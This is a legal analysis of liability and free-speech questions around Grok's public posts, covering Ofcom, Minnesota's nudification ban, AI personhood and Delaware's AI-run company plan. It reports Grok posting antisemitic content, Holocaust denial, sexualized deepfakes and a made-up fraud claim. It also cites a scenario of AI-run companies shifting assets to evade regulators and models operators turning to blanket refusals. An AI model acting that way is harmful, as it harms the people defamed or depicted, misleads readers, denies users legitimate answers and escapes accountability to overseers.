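The first rule treats a bot as a user if it interacts with users' content and is not "controlled by or on behalf of the provider" of the service. Perplexity's account on X therefore counts as a user, and X must deal with its illegal posts as it would with anyone else's. @grok is not a user if X's provider controls it or someone else does so on the provider's behalf. An Irish company, X Internet Unlimited Company, provides X in Britain and an American one provides Grok, so whether @grok is a user depends on how the two divide control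 of it. Oddly, the rule may treat a platform's own bot more leniently than someone else's.

Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, argues that the Act leaves a gap because a service has to act only on user-generated content. The output of accounts that the provider controls is not user-generated, whether a person or a chatbot writes it.

The second rule may close much of that gap. It defines user-generated content to include content made with an automated tool "applied by the user." Someone who tags @grok and asks for a picture is arguably applying a tool, no matter who controls it. The picture would then be the requester's content, and X would have to assess the risk of such pictures and remove illegal ones.

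In the United States, a company that says "the user made it" is trying to get Section 230 protection, but in Britain the same statement would help bring the picture under X's safety duties.

The second rule works less well when the illegal part did not come from the request. In July 2025, the account's standing instructions led it to post antisemitic material, and it seems strained to say that a user who had asked about something else generated that material by applying a tool. The gap is probably small for pictures that users request and larger for material the account adds on its own.

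Under Part 12 of the act, *Interpretation and final provisions*, a person who makes a content-generating tool available on a service is regarded as having control over what it generates, but only for the purposes of two subsections about who counts as a service's provider. The rule therefore doesn't settle the question for @grok.

Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12, 2026. It describes the problem as people using the Grok account to create and share deepfakes. That description fits the second rule, but Ofcom has not published a detailed legal argument. It is not investigating xAI over the illegal images that users created with the separate Grok app. Ofcom (2026) explains that the act generally does not cover pictures a chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or can be shared with the chatbot's other users. A picture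 that is not covered in a private chat may therefore be covered when it appears in a thread.

Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, goes further, arguing that the act's current duties do not cover material a model generates, even on social media. That seems too broad for public replies, because the argument relies largely on private chats that no other user can see. Rei-Anderson argues more persuasively that Parliament wrote the act to limit how illegal material spreads, so simply adding chatbots to the list of regulated services might do little about what they produce.

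Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok with their own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. On October 14, Ofcom dropped several questions about children's access to harmful content, including pornography, without making findings, because it wanted to concentrate on illegal content. It had discovered that unverified accounts could sometimes see pornography on X, but the problem was not directly related to Grok, and X had fixed it.

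Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as open. Ofcom has not issued a provisional notice of contravention, which comes before any final decision, and expected to publish another update before the end of the year. It could fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater.

Since February 6, it has been an offense in Britain to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to request one. Prosecutors can therefore charge someone who asked Grok for such an image without having to show that the person, rather than Grok, made it.

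The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on April 29, lets the government extend the illegal content duties to AI services by regulation. Ministers must report on their progress by December 31. According to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026), the act also provides for platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a report and prevent people from uploading them again. The requirement to prevent repeat uploads goes beyond the American law.

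A false sentence about a fraud fine would normally be libel, which in England is a civil wrong and not a crime. The duties about illegal content therefore don't cover it, and Ofcom could not order the operator to correct it for the food bank.

### India's threat and the French criminal inquiry

On January 2, 2026, India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done about obscene Grok images. It warned that X could otherwise lose its protection under Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, which shields services from liability for other people's content. A little over a week later, Indian officials said X had admitted shortcomings, blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts.

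The threat evidently got a quick response, but it was blunt, because losing Section 79 protection could make X liable for what all of its users post, including the millions who have never tagged Grok. It was also a strange threat if X made the pictures itself, because Section 79 covers only third-party information and X would have had no protection for them to lose. X does not appear to have lost its protection since. In February, India instead tightened its general rules, requiring labels on realistic AI-generated content and cutting the time for obeying an official removal order from 36 hours to three.

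French prosecutors are investigating whether anyone committed a crime. In November 2025, they extended an existing investigation of X to cover a reply in which Grok wrote, in French, that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection against typhus. Holocaust denial is a crime in France. They added the sexualized pictures to the investigation in January, searched X's Paris office on February 3, and summoned Musk and former chief executive Linda Yaccarino for voluntary interviews in April. The suspected offenses include complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of minors.

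Unlike a safety regulator, a criminal court has to decide who is responsible, because prosecutors must connect the offense to a person or company and usually prove intent. Nobody at xAI seems to have chosen the sentence about Auschwitz, but the prosecutors may have a stronger case over the pictures. Le Monde reported in March that they suspected Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value. If they could prove that, they would have evidence of a person's intent, which nearly every other dispute over an AI account's posts lacks. No trial appears to have begun.

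## Is the post protected speech, and whose right is it?

In the United States, laws and court rulings about what an AI account may post must also satisfy the First Amendment. The text of a public reply probably gets some protection, mainly because people have a right to read it, but no appeals court appears to have decided whether generated text is protected. Companies have also taken conflicting positions on whose speech it is. In 2026, for example, xAI told a court in Colorado that Grok carries the company's own message, but told a court in Minnesota that users create Grok's pictures.

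### Three grounds for protection

Suppose a state prohibited AI accounts from accusing a charity of fraud without linking to a source. The law would have stopped the false sentence about the food bank, but it would also stop an unsourced warning about a charity that had committed fraud. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, a 2023 article by Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, discusses three grounds for protecting what a model writes, and each could support a challenge to this law.

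The operator could argue that the reply is **the company's own expression**. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that platforms express themselves when they select and arrange other people's posts. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the Colorado case, extends this reasoning to building a model: "Every choice that xAI makes when developing Grok is an expressive act." But nobody at the company had any opinion about the charity. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in *Moody*, asking whether a platform that leaves its decisions to an AI is still making an expressive choice.

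The reply could instead be **the requester's expression**, produced with a tool. Someone who has a model draw a caricature of the mayor speaks through the model much as a photographer speaks through a camera. This argument is strong for a detailed request but weak for an open question, because a resident who asks who funds a food bank expresses nothing about fraud.

The last ground is **the public's right to receive information**. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans submit a written request to receive communist propaganda from abroad. The American addressees had First Amendment rights even though the foreign authors did not. xAI relies on the case to argue that "speech need not be attributable to a speaker with First Amendment rights." A court that accepts this can protect a reply without deciding who the speaker is. The argument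 suits public replies particularly well because everyone who reads the thread has the same right as the person who asked.

### The speech ruling in *Garcia*

The best-known ruling on these arguments came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida case about a teenager's private chats. The company argued that its characters' words were protected speech. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway agreed that it could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared the app to video games and other protected media, but she thought they had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count as speech. She also took Barrett's doubts in *Moody* seriously.

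FIRE, a free speech group, criticized the ruling and supported an immediate appeal. Critics object that Conway looked at how the model produces its words, when the readers' right depends on what the words communicate. Her ruling oddly leaves the users with a right to receive something that may not be speech. If other judges extended it to hold that generated text is not speech at all, a state could forbid AI accounts from criticizing the governor without violating the First Amendment.

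The critics have the better argument about text in general, but Conway decided less than some of them suggest. She ruled only that the defendants had not yet persuaded her that the output was speech, not that it was unprotected. She could have revisited the question if the case had not settled.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

The Minnesota law that xAI is challenging passed by a combined vote of 197 to 1 and took effect on August 1, 2026. It prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting people use a tool that "nudifies" a picture. A tool nudifies a picture if it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to that person. The state can seek civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages. The law applies whether or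 not the person in the picture consented, but it exempts pictures to which a human creator has applied substantial skill and judgment.

The ban probably covers some pictures that the federal Take It Down Act leaves out. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) gives the example of a tool that alters a picture of a fully clothed person to show them in a Speedo. On that reading, the law could also apply to a picture made in response to "put her in a bikini." xAI might answer that no reasonable person who saw the request above the picture would believe the picture was real. It is unclear whether a court would judge the picture alone or together with the thread.

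xAI sued on July 27. It accepts that Minnesota may want to stop people from spreading fake nudes of others without their consent, but argues that the law restricts far too much speech:

- It covers some pictures without nudity, and people who want an altered picture of themselves.
- It has no exception for political, artistic or medical images, such as one that turns a male politician into a shirtless strongman.
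- It penalizes a company that forbids such pictures and tries to block them, even if the company did not know about the one at issue.
- The Take It Down Act and Minnesota's own deepfake law already address the harm in narrower ways.

Some people who dislike nudification tools agree with much of this. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) points out that the Minnesota Supreme Court had already shown lawmakers how to write such a law when it upheld the state's ban on sharing real intimate pictures without consent. The ACLU of Minnesota supported an earlier version of the bill but now says the final law fails to balance free speech against the rights of the people harmed. The US Justice Department also filed in support of xAI, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). But a guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought Minnesota had a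 stronger case than California, whose law on election deepfakes had restricted political speech.

Minnesota's main answer is that xAI has no speech of its own in the case. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office says that the First Amendment interest belongs to the company's users, and that xAI cannot assert that interest for them because it forbids the pictures they want to make and has sued a user, Terry Harwood, for making them. xAI replies that it doesn't need speech of its own, because courts sometimes let a party challenge an overly broad law on behalf of other people.

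The state also argues that the ban regulates a tool, not content, quoting the phrase "not content in and of themselves" from *Dyroff*, the heroin sale case. Minnesota cites that passage to deny xAI a constitutional right, although companies usually cite it to get Section 230 protection. If judges accept the state's argument, xAI could quote their ruling in its defense the next time someone sues it over a picture.

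This part of the state's case seems strained. Nobody can tell whether a tool broke the law without looking at what its pictures show, and a ban on printing presses that print insults to the governor would also be a rule about a tool. The brief is also not entirely consistent. It says the users have the speech interest, but also that the tool works so automatically that a person's expressive contribution is "irrelevant," which would mean that hardly anyone is speaking.

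Minnesota's argument that the harm justifies the restriction is stronger, since obscenity and sexual images of real children have no First Amendment protection. It would be stronger still for an AI account. When @grok answers in a thread, it creates a picture and spreads it at the same time, and xAI says that creating a picture does less harm than spreading it.

### What the judges decided

The judges have so far avoided these questions. Judge Donovan Frank (2026), in an *Order* of July 31, refused to block the law before it took effect the next day. He wrote that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law and asked for emergency help three days before it took effect, which suggested that the harm was not immediate. His two-page order mentions neither Section 230 nor whose speech the pictures are.

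On September 4, Frank also refused to suspend the law during the lawsuit. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes his finding that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State." He again held the delay against xAI. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports that he did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. Section 230 was probably not before him, because AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists the First Amendment as xAI's only legal theory. Frank then refused to suspend the law while xAI appealed, according to Miller's *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal* (2026).

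The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, took the opposite view on October 2. It granted xAI an injunction for the length of the appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The injunction may protect only xAI, because xAI had asked Frank to stop the state from enforcing the law against the company, and since 2025 the Supreme Court has generally limited such orders to the parties in a case. News reports, however, describe the whole law as on hold.

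The order is one sentence long and gives no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it doesn't show whether the judges think the pictures are speech, or whose. A court weighs a party's chance of winning before it grants this kind of injunction, so the judges may well see merit in xAI's free speech claim. But they may instead have disagreed with Frank about the delay. In February, the same court had held a delay against a Minnesota legislator who challenged the state's election deepfake law. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that she had waited 16 months, much longer than xAI.

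The Eighth Circuit does not appear to have decided the appeal by early December. In September, the state's request to dismiss the lawsuit was still pending before Frank, according to MPR News (2026).

### Claiming the words in one case and disowning them in another

xAI's Colorado case is about a law that requires developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination when people use AI for decisions such as hiring or lending. xAI says that complying would force it to change Grok's answers, and that "Colorado cannot alter xAI's message."

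To show that the message is its own, the company describes the control developers have over a model's answers. Developers choose the training data, write the system prompts and can filter finished answers. They also prepare sample answers for training, which the company calls "an intensely editorial undertaking." In an example from the complaint, a model answers that Nikola Jokić is the best basketball player until a developer who dislikes his team retrains it to answer Shai Gilgeous-Alexander. The company also says that different companies' models answer the same question differently because their developers made different editorial choices.

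People who sue xAI over Grok's posts could cite these passages to support their claims. If the same prompt gets different results from different developers' models, the requester's prompt does not determine the result. In January, Salvaggio listed many of the same decisions to argue that xAI was responsible for the sexualized pictures.

| Case | xAI's position | Who speaks, on that view |
|---|---|---|
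| Amsterdam, March 2026 | The user makes the picture and "uses Grok as a tool" | The user |
| Colorado, April 2026 | Grok carries xAI's message, and users have a right to receive its answers anyway | xAI, or nobody in particular |
| Minnesota, July 2026 | Grok's pictures are ones "that users create" | The users |
| London (Asato), October 2026 | The company did not determine the users' prompts | The users, by implication |

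These positions conflict less than they seem to, because rights and liability can attach to different acts. xAI can call Grok's blunt design its own expression and still blame a user for requesting a picture of Jess Asato. This defense is weaker for a public reply than for a private chat, because the company's account also posts the picture, and the user's request does not determine everything in it.

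A company can also claim a reply as its protected speech and still deny that it owes the food bank anything, because protection and liability are separate questions. In *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the newspaper when it printed an advertisement it had not written, but that the newspaper would have been liable if it had published the ad's errors with actual malice. An operator could likewise claim the sentence about the fine as its own speech and deny that it was at fault for the error.

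An operator that claims an AI account's post as its own message will struggle to invoke Section 230, which requires that someone else provided the information and that the operator had no part in creating it. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit relied on the Supreme Court's statement in *Moody* that a platform's selection of posts is its own expression, and concluded that Section 230 therefore did not cover TikTok's recommendations. That reasoning is debatable for recommendations, because Congress wanted to protect services that make editorial choices about other people's posts, but it is much more convincing for text that a model generates.

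A judge would probably not hold xAI strictly to its Colorado complaint. Parties may plead alternative theories, and the rule against reversing a position in a later case usually applies only to a party that persuaded a court to accept the earlier position. Nothing in the Eighth Circuit's one-sentence order suggests that xAI persuaded anyone about whose speech Grok's pictures are. But plaintiffs can use a company's description of its own control as evidence, and the company would find that description awkward to explain away before a jury.

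A plaintiff that sues for libel, such as the food bank, is claiming that the account published a statement of fact. It would have difficulty arguing in the same case that the reply is not speech and that the First Amendment's limits on libel therefore don't apply.

Companies can avoid most of this conflict by relying on the readers' right to receive information, which does not require the companies to claim the words as their own. That right would help an operator challenge a law against unsourced accusations. It would do little for the operator in the food bank's case, because it does not remove a publisher's liability for libel.

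## Can the model itself be the speaker?

A court can protect a reply for its readers' sake without deciding whose speech it is, but the food bank needs someone to sue, and it can't sue the model. People who say that Grok "said" something may mean that the model produced the words, that it meant them, or that it should be held responsible for them. The model did produce the words, but scholars disagree about whether it can mean them, and the law currently has no way to hold a model responsible.

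### Producing, meaning and answering

The model wrote the sentence about the fine, but that does little to settle who is responsible for it. A cash register also produces the words on its receipts, but when it prints the wrong price, customers complain to the shop.

A speaker can produce a statement without meaning it. A person who accuses a charity of fraud normally believes the accusation, or at least wants other people to believe it. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, write that current AI systems do not have intentions in the way humans do. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, point to experiments in which autonomous AI agents kept pursuing a goal and developed their own strategies. Those experiments are some evidence that agents working on a task have a purpose, but they don't show that an account that made up a fine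 was trying to convince donors that the fine was real.

Gervais and Nay don't think the law has to settle the question. According to the law firm Jones Walker, they separate status (whether something is a legal person) from attribution (how the law assigns intent and responsibility). A judge could treat an AI's conduct as intentional under one legal rule, and assign it to a company, without deciding that the model has a mind or any rights.

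The model cannot be held legally responsible for the post because no legal system has yet made an AI a legal person, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). A model owns nothing, so it could not pay damages, and it could not be a defendant. It is also not an agent in the legal sense, although companies sell "AI agents." In American law, an agent is a person who acts on someone else's behalf. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of that law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

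In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called the airline's argument "a remarkable submission" and ordered it to pay the customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but nobody seems to have had more success with the argument since.

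In California, AB 316 bars a similar defense. Since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI cannot argue that the AI caused the harm on its own, as Markovic (2026) explains in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*. The operator of an AI account could not defeat a California claim by saying that the model came up with the fine by itself. The food bank would still have to prove the rest of its claim, including fault.

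### An AI agent in the Ninth Circuit

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit considered who acts when an AI agent carries out a user's request. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. When the user sends it to Amazon's website, the assistant takes screenshots, passes them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI off the site, and sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute, which applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. In March, a trial judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction.

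The appeals court threw out the injunction on August 4. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), the panel reasoned that "whoever" refers to a person and that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." It decided that the user, not Perplexity, was using this tool to enter Amazon's computers, since Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. According to a news report on Stockopedia, one judge had asked at the June hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", but the opinion did not need to answer that question.

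The part of the ruling about tools also applies well to speech. An operator seeking Section 230 protection might try to name the model as the other information content provider, which the statute defines as a "person or entity." "Entity" is a broad word, but judges who read "whoever" to exclude software would probably not extend "entity" to a model.

The part about users does not apply well to a resident who tags @grok. Comet runs on the user's own computer, and the user shops through their own Amazon account. Judge Eric Tung suggested at the hearing that one could also see the user as "giving the key to Perplexity." The resident gives no one access to an account, because the operator's system publishes the reply from the operator's own account. The resident also decided less than someone who tells Comet to buy paper towels, because that shopper chose what should happen on Amazon and the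 resident never asked for an accusation.

The panel was also interpreting a criminal statute, so it resolved doubts in the defendant's favor, and it worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary users into criminals. A libel suit usually raises neither concern. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could avoid liability in other contexts, "including tort claims," and libel is a tort. They also left open whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself gains entry.

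In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomes the decision and stresses how narrow it is. In comments on McCarthy's post, Goldman warns that a software provider may become the legally relevant actor if it crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line." That line is much easier to see for an AI account, because the operator itself publishes whatever the model writes.

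### Risky agents without intentions

If a model has no intentions, a legal rule that depends on intentions could leave people harmed by the model without a remedy. The mayor, for example, cannot prove actual malice because nobody at the operator had heard of the accusation.

Ayres and Balkin propose to solve this with two techniques courts already use for people and corporations. The first is to presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The second is to measure conduct against an objective standard, whatever anyone was thinking. Where the law would require a human to have acted knowingly or recklessly, they would ask whether the companies that designed, maintained and deployed the AI took reasonable care. Their guiding principle is that nobody should be able to reduce their legal duty by replacing a human agent with an AI.

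For libel, they rely on the objective standard. They compare a model that falsely accuses people of crimes to a defectively designed product, not to a reckless journalist. Its designers would have to choose training material carefully, filter harmful output, test for risks and keep updating the system. A warning would not excuse a careless design. When several companies build and offer a model, each company's duty would depend on its role. A user who publishes the output would face ordinary libel law, and a user who seeks damaging material about a public figure, whether or not it is true, would be treated as acting with actual malice.

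Their 2024 libel example has a human user who reads the output and decides whether to publish it. With an AI account, nobody makes that decision for the individual post. Their reasoning would put most of the duty on the operator, because that company chose to deploy the model this way. The mayor could then win by showing that the operator had left out a reasonable safeguard, without having to identify anyone who knew of the accusation.

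The biggest obstacle is the First Amendment, because neither a legislature nor a state court can simply replace the actual malice requirement with reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin answer that the requirement exists to keep people from censoring themselves, and that an AI cannot feel intimidated. But the company operating the AI can, and if it faced a negligence claim over every false reply about a politician, it might stop its account from discussing politicians. Readers would then lose accurate replies along with false ones.

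Their answer about readers is weaker. They say the standard of protection is generally the same whether a court relies on a speaker's rights or a listener's, and that listeners have no right to hear a libel published with actual malice. That is true, but if the standard is the same, a court protecting readers would have reason to keep the actual malice rule.

Requiring reasonable care may also help victims less than it seems to, as the failed negligence claim in *Walters* showed. A food bank that lost $20,000 would recover nothing from a careful operator, even though only the operator chose to run the account. Ayres and Balkin allow for strict liability where the law already imposes it on humans, but modern American libel law does not impose it.

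Gervais and Nay would presumably object to the words "without intentions," since they want courts to weigh several factors before deciding whether to treat an AI's conduct as intentional. The difference could matter if, for example, the operator's records show that the model retrieved an article saying the state had *not* fined the food bank and then posted that it had. In a human reporter, that would look like reckless disregard for the truth. A court weighing factors might treat the model's conduct the same way, while Ayres and Balkin would ask why nobody had built a check for contradictions, but the company would pay under either approach.

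### Delaware's plan for companies run by AI

Delaware is considering a way to give an AI-run business its own legal identity. The state matters because nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). A state committee proposed the legislation in June, but Quinn reported on November 19 that nobody had introduced it in the legislature. Lawmakers expect to consider it in 2027.

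Delaware's Secretary of State and the founder of the AI firm Norm Ai describe the plan in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). An AI agent would manage the daily business of an "artificial intelligence company," or AIC, which could own property, enter into obligations, and sue or be sued in its own name. Its single member, a person or another company, would have to keep it adequately funded. A committee of officials and outside experts would decide which companies to admit to a 30-month trial, and officials could suspend a company or ask a court to dissolve it.

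The member would generally not have to pay the AIC's debts. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) lists exceptions for fraud, willful lawbreaking and activities that the member knew, or should have known, fell outside the company's stated purpose. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez add one for a member who fails to fund the company properly. The bill's main drafter told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that this protection is the incentive for companies to take part, and compared it to what owners of any limited liability company have.

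Supporters argue that AI agents are already doing business and that a legal identity gives victims a clear party to hold liable. But the plan has drawn considerable criticism. WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* quotes David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, who worries about "outsourcing liability." James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee, demanded documents about the plan on October 26. Patibanda-Sanchez says the state is trying to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability.

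Even this plan would not make the model a speaker in law. The AIC would be the legal person, and the AI would only manage it. If an AIC ran the account that accused the food bank of fraud, the food bank would sue the AIC and collect from its funds. If the officials had accepted $15,000 as adequate funding, the food bank could recover at most $15,000 of its $20,000 loss from the AIC. It could collect from the AIC's member only if an exception applied, but it might still have a claim against the developer for the developer's own carelessness.

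The planned safeguards also suit customers better than victims of libel. An AIC would have to tell its business partners that it is a temporary test company and how to complain. That notice might not reach the food bank, which never did business with the account, or donors who saw only the reply. The activity log that each AIC must keep would be more useful, because it could show where the sentence about the fine came from. But Quinn notes that the draft would exempt from Delaware's public records law many records filed with the state.

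### The case against making the model a legal person

A more radical step would be to make the AI a legal person, with duties and perhaps money of its own. The usual objection is that companies would use the AI's legal status to escape liability. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that injured people could end up pursuing "assetless AI defendants" while the companies that profit from the AI avoid liability. *Operational Agency* (2026) adds that a court cannot jail an AI, and cites a 2019 European recommendation to assign liability to existing people and companies instead.

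*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* acknowledges that compulsory insurance could solve the money problem. But a legislature could just as well require the operator to buy the insurance, which would pay the food bank without anyone having to decide what a model is.

Corporations show that a legal person does not need a mind or a body, but they work because people run them. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) reproduces the summary of a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who traces nonhuman legal persons from Roman associations to Hindu idols and rivers. Rajagopalan argues that all of them acted through human officeholders whom the law could question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent can act in practice but is not a legal person, and sometimes no identifiable human stands behind it.

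Software can also copy itself. Markovic describes a study in which Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre imagine thousands of AI-run companies that move their assets to sister companies whenever a regulator acts against one of them. Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable human with real control. Markovic notes that at least four US states prohibit AI personhood, but says these bans would not stop software from running an ordinary company. Hoel and Aguirre are arguing for one side, and their scenario is much more elaborate than an account that gets a charity's finances wrong.

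Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have argued that giving AI systems certain rights could make humans safer. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) distinguishes natural persons, whose basic rights the state only recognizes, from corporate persons, which the state creates and can dissolve. An AI with corporate status would be easy to abolish, but abolishing it would not compensate the food bank. The debate about natural rights concerns what we might owe an AI, and it could matter a great deal one day without changing who should pay for a false post.

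### When headlines say that Grok apologized

Journalists often treat the model as a speaker even though the law doesn't. According to Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026), Reuters, Newsweek, CNBC and others claimed in headlines in early January 2026 that Grok had "apologized" for sexualized images of minors and was fixing its safeguards. A user had asked Grok to write the apology.

The article *No, Grok can’t really “apologize” for posting non-consensual sexual images* shows how little Grok's apology meant. One user asked for "a heartfelt apology note" and another asked it to "issue a defiant non-apology," and the account produced both within 24 hours of each other. Some news reports repeated Grok's claim that fixes were coming, although neither X nor xAI had confirmed it.

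Techdirt says that Grok "has no sense of what is happening." That may be right, but we can dismiss the apology without settling what goes on inside a model. A person who apologizes takes a position, and others can later hold them to it. The account took two opposite positions because two people asked for them, and readers could not learn from either post what the company had decided, knew or planned to do.

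The same account can also carry real company statements, which makes the mistake easier to make. After the antisemitic posts of July 2025, a series of posts apologized for the bot's "horrific behavior." *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'* (Ha, 2025) attributed them to Grok but added that they appeared to be an official xAI statement, not generated text. *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (AFP, 2025) attributed the apology to the company. A reader can look for a user's request above the post, as there was in January, but an operator could remove most of the doubt by posting official statements from a separate account.

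For a journalist, a generated apology is not a company statement, because it isn't evidence of what anyone at the company believes. The company can still be liable for what the account posts. The court in Hamburg attributed the false claim about Campact to xAI although nobody at xAI had approved it, and Air Canada had to pay for a promise that no employee had made.

### Does a humanlike AI draw blame away from its maker?

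If readers think the account has a mind, they might blame it and forget the company. In three studies published as *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), Minjoo Joo found that people blamed an AI more for a moral transgression when they saw it as having a humanlike mind. But blame is not a fixed amount, so people who blame the AI more do not necessarily blame the company less.

Research on brands even suggests the opposite. In *When Algorithms Fail* (2021), Raji Srinivasan and Gülen Sarial-Abi report eight studies of how consumers react when a company's mistake harms people. Consumers judged the brand less harshly when an algorithm had made the error than when a person had, but they were harsher when the algorithm seemed more human.

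The way an AI is described can also shift responsibility from one person to another. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020) described the AI behind a painting to some participants as a tool and to others as an agent. Those who read the agent description assigned less responsibility to the artist who used the system and more to the technologist who built it. In a public thread, the requester roughly corresponds to the artist and the developer to the technologist.

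Neither the brand studies nor the art experiment tested a public reply, and a jury that hears weeks of evidence may react differently from someone who reads a short description. If the studies' results apply to AI accounts, an operator that gives its account a humanlike personality should expect more of the blame for the account's posts.

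## How does each answer change what developers build?

Blame changes what a company builds mainly when it costs the company money. An operator that pays for none of the harm its AI account does has little financial reason to prevent it. If the operator has to pay for all of the harm, it may find it cheapest to have the account refuse useful questions. The known cases only partly fit this pattern. Companies have sometimes blocked a person's name instead of trying to correct an error about that person, as the pattern would predict. But in the two big Grok scandals, publicity and regulators seem to have prompted xAI to act before any private lawsuit did.

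For an AI account, alignment means replying accurately, refusing harmful requests, and considering the strangers who will read the thread.

### The company's calculation

A company that wants to keep its costs down will pick the safeguard for which this sum is lowest:

cost of the safeguard + s × expected harm

Here s is the share of the harm the company must pay for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The following example uses invented figures, in millions of dollars a month.

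| Safeguard | Cost | Harm to others | Loss to users | Company pays at s = 0.2 | At s = 0.5 | At s = 1.0 | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | **0.40** | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| Better fact-checking | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | **0.80** | 1.30 | **1.3** |
| Refusing all questions about named people | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.94 | 1.00 | **1.10** | 2.6 |

At s = 0.2, fact-checking costs the company 0.3 and saves it only 0.2 in compensation, so the company does nothing. At 0.5, the saving rises to 0.5, so the company fact-checks. At 1.0, the company refuses every question about a named person, because refusing costs 0.6 more than fact-checking but saves another 0.8 in compensation.

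Fact-checking is still the best choice for society. Refusal looks cheaper to the company only because users bear the loss of 1.5. A homeowner who can't find out whether a builder has a fraud conviction may hire the wrong builder, but can't sue the company over its account's refusal to answer.

In this example, the company chooses fact-checking whenever s is between 0.3 and 0.75. It would also choose fact-checking at s = 1.0 if refusals cost it a little over 0.2 in lost business, which is only about a seventh of what users lose. Competition for users can therefore limit refusals. Competition probably works less well for an AI account than for a paid chatbot, because many people who benefit from a public reply only read the thread and pay the operator nothing.

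### How the choice of speaker changes s

| Who counts as the speaker | The operator's s | What the operator has reason to build |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Up to 1, but lower if few victims sue | Fact-checking or refusals, depending on how much it pays |
| The requester | Near 0 | Ways to identify and suspend users |
| The platform | Near 0, unless the platform passes the cost on or is the same company | Whatever the platform demands |
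| The model | 0, unless the law requires a fund or insurance | Whatever attracts users |
| Nobody | 0 | Whatever attracts users |

Even if the law makes the operator responsible for everything, its s may be far below 1. The food bank has to notice the reply, find a lawyer and prove its case. If only a fifth of the harm leads to a payment, s is 0.2 and the company in the example does nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that it can be hard to trace a harm to a specific design choice, partly because companies don't publish everything about how they manage risks.

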